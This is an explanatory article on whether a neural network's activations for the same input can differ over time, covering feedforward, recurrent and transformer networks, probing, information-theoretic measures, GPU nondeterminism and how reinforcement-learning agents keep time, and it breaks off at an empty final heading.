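# Temporal context in neural network representations: whether the same input produces different activations at different times

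## What does it mean for activations to depend on when an input occurs?

An artificial neural network is a function that uses layers of simple units to turn an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum, and outputs one number, called its activation. "Activation" can also refer to the vector of these numbers for a whole layer. Training adjusts the weights. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from moment to moment.

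Many networks control something over time, such as a game character or a robot arm. At each time step, the network receives an observation, which is the information available from the environment at that step, and outputs an action. Its policy is the mapping from what it observes, and possibly remembers, to its choice of action. An episode is a run of steps from a starting situation to an end point or a time limit. The history consists of the observations and actions before the current step.

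Suppose a network receives the same video frame at steps 3 and 300 of an episode, with its weights unchanged. Whether the activations match depends on the network's architecture, what other inputs accompany the frame, and what one means by "when".

### Three architectures

A feedforward network computes its activations from the current input alone and stores nothing between steps:

aₜ = f(oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ stands for the activations, and f is the fixed function that training produced. A recurrent network also passes a vector of its own activations, the hidden state hₜ, from each step to the next:

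hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The hidden state starts each episode at a set value, and every later value depends on the one before, so the observation at step 1 can still affect the activations at step 300. This isn't guaranteed, because if training drove the weights on hₜ₋₁ to zero, the network would behave like a feedforward network, with activations that depend only on the current observation.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a language model and encoded observations in a policy. The activations at the current token draw on its context, meaning all the tokens that the network can attend to at that point:

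aₜ = f(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

In the usual language model, the activations at each position can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) formally states this property as "causal prefix invariance".

One network can mix these types. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained an agent whose image-processing layers feed a recurrent module. The image layers come before the recurrent module, so the same frame produces the same activations in them at any step. Earlier inputs can affect activations only in the recurrent module and the layers after it. Any question about "the network's activations" therefore has to specify a layer.

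Memory matters for a policy when the current observation doesn't fully identify the state of the environment. The state is a full description of the environment's situation, enough to determine the probability of each outcome of an action. A task is fully observable if each observation identifies the state, and partially observable if different states can look alike. Under partial observability, a policy without memory is in general suboptimal, as *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) points out. The T-Maze is a standard example. In the version described in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022), the agent starts by observing a cue, Up or Down, that indicates where the treasure lies. It then walks along a corridor of identical-looking cells and has to turn at the far end. The junction looks the same in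 both layouts, and the layouts are equally likely, so a policy without memory can do no better than chance there.

### History dependence, time information and use

People who ask whether a network "knows what time it is" may mean any of three things. History dependence means that the same current input produces different activations after different histories. Time information means that an observer could infer elapsed time or the order of events from the activations, whatever the source. Use means that changing the encoded history or time information while keeping the current input fixed changes the network's behavior.

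*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small game that separates time information from history dependence. The agent starts in place A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to place B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 at every further step there. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to wait in A and jump at the last step. But A looks the same at every step, so without knowing the time, the agent's best feasible policy is to always stay in A. The paper proposes adding the remaining time to the agent's input.

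A feedforward policy that receives this input can have different activations at every step, and an observer could tell from them how much time is left. The activations can carry this time information without depending on history, because the policy stores nothing from earlier steps. Given place A and the reading "one step left", it produces the same activations whatever inputs came before, if any.

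In the reverse case, a recurrent network receives a red or green light at the first step and a blank screen from then on. One hidden unit goes to 1 for red or 0 for green and stays there. The activations on the blank screen depend on which colour came first, which is history dependence, but for either colour they are the same at step 5 as at step 500, so nobody could read the elapsed time from them.

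Suppose that network had one more unit, which increased by one at each step and had no outgoing connection except to itself. An observer could read the elapsed time exactly from that unit, but the network's behavior would not change.

Something like this idle counter occurs in trained networks. Researchers usually look for encoded information with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a chosen quantity from activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language-processing models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions that information can go unused when it is left over from earlier processing and later computation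 never accesses it.

A failed probe does not show that information is absent, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the presence of information from its linear decodability, which is all that a linear probe can test. A successful probe can also mislead. *Representation in large language models* (2025), following Levinstein and Herrmann, notes that the probe may have learned to detect another feature that correlated with the intended one in its training data. This is a constant concern when probing for time, because many things in an episode change steadily as it goes on.

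Showing that a network uses temporal context requires an intervention. *SAGE* (2025) reports a small example with a robot that sorts red and blue blocks. The robot's policy takes in the camera image and an inferred state, a number that represents the stage of the task. The experimenters left both colours on the table and overrode the inferred state, setting it to 0 or 1 while keeping the image the same. The robot's choice of block changed with this number. This shows that the policy uses the inferred state, but it doesn't test whether that state matches the actual stage of the task.

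Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw finer distinctions in *Use and usability*. They ask whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could process, and whether those stages use it. In their example, a rat in a maze might carry legible information about the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find food. These distinctions help explain why information can go unused, but the gap that causes the most trouble in practice is between information that somebody can decode and information that affects behaviour.

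### The claims in bits

Information theory gives exact definitions of history dependence and time information. Entropy measures uncertainty about a quantity. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among eight equally likely steps has 3 bits. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) defines the mutual information of two quantities as the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction, on average, for someone who already knows a third quantity.

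Write A for the activations, H for the history, O for the current input and T for the time step. History dependence is then

I(A;H|O) > 0

In words: to someone who already knows the current input, the activations reveal something further about the past. Time information is

I(A;T) > 0

which means that the activations reveal something about the time step, with no allowance made for what the input reveals already.

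Both measures give the expected results in the toy cases. If the jumping game lasts eight steps and the feedforward policy's activations differ at each clock reading, I(A;T) is 3 bits. I(A;H|O) is zero because the input includes the clock and fully determines the activations. In the network that stores a colour, with red and green equally likely, I(A;H|O) is 1 bit on the blank screen and I(A;T) is zero.

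The second formula is deliberately not conditioned on O, so it includes information about time that comes from the current input. A feedforward policy that drives a car past numbered houses has time information in this sense simply because the scenery changes as time passes. Pohl and colleagues discuss the same problem with apples. A brain response that seems to track ripeness may be tracking colour, which can be tested by holding colour fixed and checking whether the response still depends on ripeness. The equivalent here is I(A;T|O), the information about time that the activations carry beyond what the current input supplies. In a network with a fixed starting state and no internal randomness, the history and the current input together determine the activations, so this extra information must come through the history. I(A;T|O) therefore cannot exceed I(A;H|O), and if it is above zero, the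 activations depend on history.

Both quantities are averages over the histories that occur. If an agent always reaches a given input by the same route, that input contributes nothing to I(A;H|O), even in a recurrent network that would respond differently after another route. A value of zero may therefore reflect the agent's behavior or the experimenter's choice of episodes.

The T-Maze shows that these numbers can far exceed what a task requires. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a maze with a corridor of length 50 and estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, which is the probability distribution over states given the history. In this maze the history determines the state exactly, so the belief amounts to the true layout and position. There are 102 possibilities, or about 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5 bits. The cue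 accounts for at most 1 bit of that, so the remaining 5.5 or so must concern position, which equals the number of elapsed steps for an agent that walks straight ahead.

The agent can choose the right action without counting steps, by going forward in the corridor and turning at the junction according to the cue. But the networks' training target was the Q-function, which gives the expected future reward for each action, with distant rewards discounted. Its value depends on how far away the treasure is, and Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy. The step count may well affect the values that such a network outputs without changing the action. A claim that the network uses the step count therefore has to specify whether it is used to estimate values or to choose actions.

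Use has no comparable formula. Pohl and colleagues insist that use is a causal notion and that mutual information, like correlation, cannot establish it. Activity and behaviour can share information because both depend on the same stimulus, even if neither affects the other.

### Steps, order and clock time

T can also be measured in either steps or clock time. Steps are the most natural measure for a network, since a recurrent network updates its hidden state once per step. In Deverett and colleagues' task, the agent had to measure an interval of 10 to 100 frames and then reproduce it. At 60 frames per second, that is 167 to 1,667 milliseconds. If the same frames were shown at half the speed, every interval would take twice as long in clock time, but the sequence of inputs and activations would not change.

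Activations can also depend on the order of events, which is different from the number of steps. A unit that stores the latest colour has different values after red then green and after green then red, while a step counter has the same value after both because each sequence takes two steps. The sorting robot's stage variable also depends on order, since it indicates whether a block has moved yet, however long each part of the task takes.

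A network can get information about wall-clock time, the hour or date in the outside world, only from its inputs. Daylight in a camera image or a timestamp in a text may indicate the time. If a user returns to a conversation with a language model after a week and the software adds no date, the model receives the same context as it would have after a minute.

### Where the input ends

All of these answers depend on what counts as part of the input. In the eight-step game, the feedforward policy has no history dependence if the clock is counted as input. If an experimenter records only the agent's place and leaves the clock out of O, the input appears to be the same at all eight steps while the activations differ, and I(A;H|O) is 3 bits for the same network. Lambrechts and colleagues' networks receive the agent's previous action along with each observation, so two moments with the same observation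 may differ in input.

"Input" normally means only what arrives from outside the network at the current step, because if the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ also counted as an input, even a recurrent network would be a fixed function of its inputs. By definition, its activations would then not depend on history.

There is no such settled convention for what counts as the input to a transformer. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) show in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a text-generating transformer is equivalent to a recurrent network whose state grows with every token. The state consists of the keys and values, the vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens. Suppose the word "bank" appears once after "river" and once after "savings". If the input is the whole text, the two inputs differ, so different activations are expected. If the input is only the current token and the keys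 and values are a state, the same input has produced different activations after different histories. The computation is identical under both descriptions, and Oren and colleagues note that their argument holds even if the software recomputes the keys and values each time instead of storing them.

Baker and colleagues observe that the boundary around a system's internal states could instead include the body or parts of the environment. One agent trained by Deverett and colleagues could be treated this way. It was purely feedforward, and it learned to reproduce intervals, though more slowly and less accurately than their recurrent agent. It moved its gaze along a stereotyped path across the screen, so that where it was looking indicated how much time had passed. The network by itself stores nothing, but the network and the screen together keep a record of the interval.

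## Can a feedforward network respond differently to the same input?

A feedforward network with fixed weights and deterministic arithmetic always produces the same activations for the same input. Its first layer computes

a⁽¹⁾ = φ(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾)

where x is the input, W⁽¹⁾ and b⁽¹⁾ are numbers that training has set, and φ is the fixed function that each unit applies to its sum. If x, W⁽¹⁾ and b⁽¹⁾ are the same on two occasions, a⁽¹⁾ is the same too. The second layer receives only a⁽¹⁾, so its activations also match, and so on up to the output. The time step and the earlier inputs appear nowhere in this computation, so I(A;H|O) is zero.

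A feedforward network responds the same way each time if its weights have not changed, the whole input is the same, nothing else enters the computation, and the arithmetic gives the same result each time. If the network seems to respond differently to the same input, at least one of these conditions is false.

### Policies without memory

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network of 15 convolutional layers that steers an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. It expresses the 32,768 activations at one point in the network as a function of the maze layout, the position of the cheese and the position of the agent, but not the agent's route. The researchers could therefore map the policy across a whole maze by placing the agent on each open square and running the network once. One run per square would not be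 enough for a recurrent policy, because its output can also depend on earlier inputs.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to get past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the far end of the level. Interpretability researchers later trained a non-recurrent network on the game, partly to avoid having to visualize several frames at once. The network receives one 64×64 image per step and has no memory of earlier images. Since a still image of a jump doesn't show whether the agent is rising or falling, the game paints two small squares in the corner whose shades give the agent's horizontal and vertical velocity.

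The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200. When the researchers stepped through some of the failures, they found that the agent's lack of memory was often the cause. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and the saw came back into view too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the platform below the agent went out of view, and the agent didn't move far enough to land on it.

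The determinism argument explains the first failure. While the enemy completely covers the saw, the image is the same as it would be if there were no saw, so the activations and the probability of each action are also the same. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the failures had this cause. Bad luck also contributed, because the game draws each action at random from the network's probabilities. This randomness can make an agent behave differently on two occasions even when its activations are identical.

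### Inputs that contain more than the current frame

When a feedforward network seems to respond differently to the same input, the reason is most often that the input includes more than the experimenter has in mind. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their game-playing network the last four frames as a single input, a technique called frame stacking. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, explain the benefit using Pong, where one screen shows the ball's position but several are needed to show its velocity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents stacking as a way to infer motion without a recurrent network.

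Hausknecht and Stone also examined a network that received ten stacked frames of Pong, and found that some filters in its second layer responded to the ball moving in a particular direction. Such a filter can respond differently to two histories that end on the same screen if the ball was moving left in one and right in the other. This is history dependence if O is the latest screen, but not if O is the whole stack.

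Suppose a network receives four stacked frames and a lamp on the screen can flash for one frame. Write 1 for a frame with the flash and 0 for a frame without it. One unit in the first layer gives the lamp's pixel weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, from the oldest frame to the newest. At step 6, three histories compare as follows:

| History | Frames 1 to 6 | Input at step 6 | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
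| No flash | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Flash five frames back | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Flash two frames back | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0.2 |

The first two histories give the network identical inputs, so every activation is identical, whatever the weights. The third history can produce different activations but doesn't have to. For example, a unit that weighted only the newest frame would output 0 in all three cases.

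After step 4, the flash moves back through the stack. The unit outputs 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at steps 4 to 7, then 0 from step 8 onwards. For those four steps, an observer could tell from its output how long ago the lamp flashed. The example assumes that the flash changes nothing else on the screen. If it also opened a door, the open door could affect the activations long after the flash had left the stack. Feedforward policies can keep time through lasting changes of this kind.

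In practice the window is short. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the agent receives a new image every fourth frame, so four images span 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second at 60 frames per second. During the first three steps of an episode there are fewer than four images, and the software fills the empty slots with zeros. The number of empty slots therefore identifies the exact step, but this time information disappears at step 4, when all the slots are full.

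Researchers have tested whether the extra frames matter in Leela Chess Zero, whose network runs afresh at each move but whose input includes the past eight board states. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), they kept the current board and replaced the earlier ones with zeros, copies of the current board or an invented history. The output usually changed little, but in some cases it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. They then finetuned the network to behave the same with or without the earlier boards, and it played as well as before. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same finetuned version. The rare large changes are a problem for anyone interpreting such a network, because a test on a handful of positions could easily miss them.

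Some policies also receive their previous action and reward. Although this input covers only one step, a policy can use the previous action to pass information on indefinitely. In a game with two buttons that do nothing, for example, a feedforward policy could press the first after a red light and the second after a green light, then keep repeating its last press. Its activations would depend on the light's colour for as long as it kept pressing, even though the network stores nothing.

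A step counter, such as the remaining time in Pardo and colleagues' game, is another input that is easy to overlook. An experimenter can find such inputs by reading the code that assembles the input, recording everything that enters the first layer, and varying one part at a time while holding the current observation fixed.

### Networks that change between presentations

Many training programs rescale each observation before the network receives it, using a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the observations so far:

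x′ = (x − μ)/σ

Normalization turns a speed reading of 10 into 3 when the running mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. If later observations raise these to 6 and 4, the same reading becomes 1, so the network receives a different input. The difference carries information about the past, but only as a summary of all the readings so far, possibly from many episodes. Freezing the mean and standard deviation removes this difference.

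The weights may also change between two appearances of the same input. In Mnih and colleagues' training procedure, the program updates the weights after every step of play, so a frame that appears at steps 3 and 300 of a training episode is processed with weights that are 297 updates apart. Each update draws on stored experience, so the new weights also reflect the past. But this is learning, and it doesn't show whether the network depends on history when its weights are fixed. Comparing saved copies of the weights will show whether they changed, and running both frames through one copy removes the effect.

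### Random numbers and other inputs in the batch

During training, dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Cobbe and colleagues got their best dropout results on CoinRun with a probability of 0.1. If the same frame goes through the network twice at that setting, dropout will zero about 18% of the units it applies to on one pass but not the other (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

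These differences carry no information about the past, because the random draws don't depend on it. The activations vary for a given input, but I(A;H|O) is still zero. The same is true of noise that a program adds to the activations or weights, as long as it draws the noise independently each time. An experimenter can recognize this kind of variation by repeating the same history and input, first with the noise on and then with the random seed fixed or the noise switched off. If the activations differ between repeats only in the first case, the random numbers caused the differences.

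Batch normalization can make a network's response to one input depend on other inputs. Networks usually process several inputs at once, as a batch, and this technique takes each unit's value, subtracts the unit's mean across the batch, and divides by its standard deviation. If a unit computes 6 for some frame and the standard deviation is 2, the result is 1 when the batch mean is 4 and −1 when it is 8. Cobbe and colleagues used the current batch's statistics in training and a moving average in testing. Once that average is frozen, the network is again a fixed function of its input.

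If someone leaves batch normalization in training mode by mistake, a frame's activations vary with the other frames in the batch. When the batch consists of consecutive frames from one episode, each frame's activations can contain information about earlier frames, and even about later ones. When the other frames are unrelated, the variation contains no information about the episode. The mistake can be detected by running the same frame in different batches and comparing its activations.

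Mixture-of-experts models can have a related dependence even after training. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) notes that routing and limits on each expert's capacity can make the choice of experts depend on other sequences in the batch. The same token may then pass through different weights when it is batched with different requests.

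### Rounding errors on shared servers

Even without any of these mechanisms, the same text can produce slightly different activations in a language model. The determinism argument covers a transformer if the whole context counts as the input, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

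Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation for why the order of additions changes from one run to the next, which is that a graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads in parallel and adds their results in whatever order they finish. The lab quotes *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) as an example of this explanation. A language model's forward pass, the computation from input to output, usually contains no additions of that kind. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

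The lab instead traces the variation to batch size. Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently depending on batch size. In another test, the lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Each computation was repeatable, but the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The test was deliberately harsh, with 4,096 terms as large as a million in each sum.

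To see how much this affects text, the lab asked the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the most probable next token. The lab got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Presumably the two continuations had almost equal probabilities, so a rounding difference could reverse their order. Once one token differs, the model processes a different context from then on, and its activations differ by more than rounding error.

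The lab then switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is good evidence for the lab's explanation, because the model and the prompt stayed the same. But the fix was slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

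These kernels are batch-invariant, which Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) define in *God Does Not Play Dice* to mean that a given sample always gets the same output, bit for bit, regardless of the batch's size, its other contents and the sample's position in it. They found violations in 19 of 83 kernels written by AI agents. Their definition assumes fixed hardware and software, because changing either can also change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that different generations of GPU may use different kernels and may also round differently inside their matrix units.

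This variation sets a noise floor for comparing activations. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how small discrepancies carry through the layers and from one generated token to the next, so comparisons in deeper layers or longer outputs need more caution. Running both inputs on the same machine with the same software and batch size should remove most of the variation.

Rounding differences caused by server load normally carry no information about the conversation, since they depend on how many other people are using the server. But the order of additions can also depend on how the server divides up a single request. Suppose a kernel processes a text of 128 tokens in blocks of 32. If all the tokens arrive together, there are four blocks. If the keys and values for the first 80 are already stored, some kernels process those 80 and the new 48 separately, which takes three blocks plus two. In exact arithmetic,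 reusing stored keys and values gives the same result as recomputing them, but on a real GPU the last digits may differ. Those digits could then carry a little information about the past, namely whether the text arrived all at once or in pieces.

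## How can a feedforward policy keep time?

A feedforward policy stores nothing between steps, but the state of its environment persists, and changes in that state can indicate how much time has passed. For example, shadows lengthen, a score rises, or a robot gets further from its starting point.

### The limit set by the input

Let O be everything that enters the network at one step. Since O determines a feedforward network's activations A, they add nothing to what O reveals about the time step T, so I(A;T|O) = 0. The information that O and A together carry about T can be split in two ways:

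I(O;T) + I(A;T|O) = I(A;T) + I(O;T|A)

The second term is zero and the last cannot be negative, which gives

I(A;T) ≤ I(O;T)

The activations cannot contain more information about time than the input does. The difference, I(O;T|A), is the time information in the input that the activations lose.

Suppose a dot moves across a screen by 0.1 per step, so its position at step t is x = 0.1t, and a unit computes max(0, 2x − 0.4). The unit outputs 0.6 at step 5 and 1.2 at step 8. An observer can recover the step from any output a above zero, because t = 5a + 2. The output is 0 at both steps 1 and 2, so the observer can't tell them apart. Over an episode of eight equally likely steps, the unit's output therefore carries 2.75 bits of information about the time, while the dot's position carries 3.

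If we hold the dot at 0.5, the unit outputs 0.6 at every step from then on, and the observer decodes "step 5" however long the episode continues. Freezing the scene this way helps test where time information comes from, because a recurrent network with an internal counter could keep counting even when the screen doesn't change.

With four stacked frames, the activations can keep changing for three more steps, until every frame in the stack shows the dot at 0.5. A recurrent network may also settle into a constant state when nothing moves, so activations that stop changing don't prove that a network has no memory.

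The bound applies to the amount of information, not its format. A layer that has recognized the digits of an on-screen clock holds no more information about time than the pixels do, but that information is easier to decode from the layer.

The bound's starting point, that O fixes A, also bears on a puzzling suggestion in *How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020). Meyes and colleagues trained a feedforward policy to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. They plotted a layer's activations in two dimensions, with one point for each of 1,000 steps. The points followed one path during the swing-up and another while the cart steadied the pole, then switched back and forth between two paths during balancing. An observer could therefore tell the stage of the episode from the activations.

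Meyes and colleagues expected the activations to converge as the states became more alike. When they didn't, the researchers suggested that the same state might evoke different activations depending on when the network receives it. If "same state" means the same input, a feedforward network with fixed weights can't produce different activations for it. Their evidence concerns very similar states, and there is good reason to expect these to produce different activations in a balancing task, because a pole leaning slightly left needs the opposite push from one leaning slightly right.

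### Time limits

Pardo and colleagues, whose jumping game showed the value of including time in the input, supplied the remaining time as a single number between −1 and 1. They note that elapsed time works equally well if the time limit never varies.

In another of their games, the agent drives a car stuck in a queue, nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The agent receives a reward only for reaching the exit.

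The best action can depend on the time even when the car's position doesn't change. When a car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), while overtaking at once succeeds 88% of the time (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8). Pardo and colleagues mapped the probability of overtaking for each position and remaining time. The agent with a clock adapted its choices to both, as the optimal policy does. Agents without a clock learned fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous actions that depended on position alone. Because the map varies the remaining time at each fixed position, it is direct evidence that the policy uses time information.

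The clock also improved performance on many of 19 simulated control tasks. One of them rewards a one-legged robot, Hopper, for travelling forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that received the remaining time as input learned to dive forward just before the end to gain extra distance, but the standard agent didn't.

The agent would fall after the dive if the simulation continued, so diving is the wrong policy if the time limit exists only to make training convenient. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues left the clock out and changed the learning rule to count the reward the agent could expect after the cut-off. An agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

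Agents without a clock often perform fairly well, partly because observations such as the distance travelled can stand in for the time. An agent may instead need only the time if every episode starts in the same state and nothing in it is random. The best policy can then be open-loop, which means it follows a fixed sequence of actions and ignores observations. A feedforward network can implement such a policy by mapping each clock reading to an action.

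In a later study, *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of language agents negotiated against a real deadline. All of them received the total time at the start, and some also received the remaining seconds at every turn. The agents that received the remaining time had an advantage. To find out why, the experimenters added one condition that repeated the total at each turn and another that instructed the agents to estimate the time themselves. These conditions help separate the effect of knowing the remaining time from the effect of being reminded that there is a deadline.

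*AgentTime* (2026) tests whether agents can tell how long their own tasks took and whether they work for as long as a user requests. It points out that an agent could remember everything that happened in a run and still misjudge how long the run took.

### On-screen timers

Many games display a clock, and agents can learn to rely on it even when their designers don't want them to. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* and rewarded them for moving forward. Their saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard, along with clouds and textures that scroll backward as the character advances.

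They then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target, a reward of 5,000. Because the game is deterministic, the numbers on the scoreboard track progress through a level. An agent can therefore learn what to do at each reading without seeing any obstacles, which makes it close to open-loop.

The behavior a policy learns from the scoreboard is of little use on a new level. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

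These results show that the scoreboard is enough to learn the training levels and that hiding it helps on new ones. But they come from comparing agents trained on different images. To show that a particular trained agent uses the timer, an experimenter would have to change the timer in that agent's input.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran an experiment of this kind with a displayed score, which normally rises during a game and so works as a rough clock. Their feedforward agent played Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and saliency maps often highlighted the score as strongly as the agent's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, or replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.

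All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. The agent did worse when the score jumped around. The saliency of the score followed nearly the same course in every case, so the maps gave almost no indication of how much a change would affect the reward. Atrey and colleagues also reviewed 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers and found more direct experimental evidence for only 3. One of the 46 claims was that an agent in a racing game recognized the time of day from the background colour.

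The Amidar experiment shows that the displayed score affects behaviour, but not that the agent uses it as a clock. A score that jumps from 40 to 180 and back never occurs in normal play and may simply disrupt the network. A more specific test would display the score from another moment of a normal game and check whether the agent then acts as it usually does at that moment.

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction that separates two ways a timer can do harm. The researchers treat an agent as an encoder, which extracts features from the image, followed by layers that choose the action. The encoder might pass on the timer along with everything important, and the later layers may then treat one situation at two times as two different situations. Or the encoder might pass on the timer but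 drop information about obstacles, which the later layers cannot recover. To tell these cases apart, the researchers move the agent to a new environment and retrain only the later layers. If performance recovers, the encoder had kept what the agent needed.

They tested this in mazes where the colour of a key and door indicated the door's location during training but not during testing. On a scale where the largest possible loss is about 1, an agent with the full image lost 0.91, and retraining the later layers recovered 0.65 of that. An agent whose image didn't show the door lost 0.84 and recovered only 0.23. The scoreboard-only Sonic agent would be an extreme case of the second kind, since its input never included the obstacles.

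### Keeping time by moving

In Deverett and colleagues' experiment, agents had to reproduce a time interval without a clock on the screen. In each trial, the agent looked at a central cross and a "Go" target appeared. A red "Ready" cue flashed, and after an interval of 10 to 100 frames, in steps of 10, a yellow "Set" cue flashed. The agent then had to wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to the target, and it was rewarded if the two intervals matched within a tolerance. The recurrent and feedforward agents had the same image-processing layers but differed in the 128-unit module that followed.

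The recurrent agent was almost perfectly accurate at all ten intervals. It also did well on intervals it hadn't been trained on, including some outside the training range, so it had learned a general rule instead of ten separate durations. The researchers summarized the activity of its hidden units by the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most variation. This value rose steadily between "Ready" and "Set", then took the same amount of time to fall back to its starting level. After a longer interval, it fell from a higher point.

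The feedforward agent's waits varied more than the recurrent agent's, and the variation grew with interval length. The feedforward agent waited too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest, and it did worse than the recurrent agent on new intervals. Humans and monkeys show similar patterns, and a model built for human timing roughly fitted the agent's behaviour.

The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the centre while it measured the interval. The feedforward agent instead used a stereotyped gaze path as a clock. Its gaze started along this path at "Ready" and switched at "Set" to another path that led to the target, so the point where it switched recorded the length of the interval.

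A simplified route with two rows of cells shows why this works. The target is at the left end of the lower row. At "Ready", the gaze starts moving right along the upper row, one cell per frame. At "Set", it drops to the lower row and moves left at the same speed. If "Set" comes after 30 frames, the gaze is 30 cells out and needs 30 frames to get back. The policy needs only three rules, each based on the current image alone: move right in the upper row, move left in the lower row, and change rows at the "Set" flash.

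Deverett and colleagues inferred this strategy from gaze paths averaged over successful trials and did not test it by holding the gaze still. The conclusion is still fairly safe, because a feedforward module can't store the interval. The image has to contain it, and only the agent's gaze changes the image between the flashes. With the gaze fixed, every frame between "Ready" and "Set" should look the same, and the agent couldn't tell frame 20 from frame 80. The recurrent agent should be able to keep counting. But its gaze also drifted steadily towards the target after "Set", so holding it still might show that the image helps that agent too.

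A recurrent module with fixed random weights worked as well as a trained one. The random connections evidently kept enough of a trace of the past for the trained layers after them to decode. The researchers also tried computing the learning updates from segments of 10 steps instead of 100. This severely impaired the feedforward agent but not the recurrent one, probably because the feedforward agent has to learn a long series of eye movements that earn no reward until the end.

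Deverett and colleagues call the strategy "autostigmergy". Stigmergy is coordination through the environment, as when ants follow a scent trail left by other ants. Here the agent coordinates with itself. They compare it to a study in which rats learned to time an interval by performing a fixed routine of movements. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025), which covers memory in robot learning, cites their work as an example of memory held in lasting changes to the environment. It separately lists intervals encoded in learned action sequences, and the gaze strategy seems to fit better there, because the agent leaves no mark on the screen and would lose its record of the time if something moved its gaze back to the centre.

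### Records in the environment

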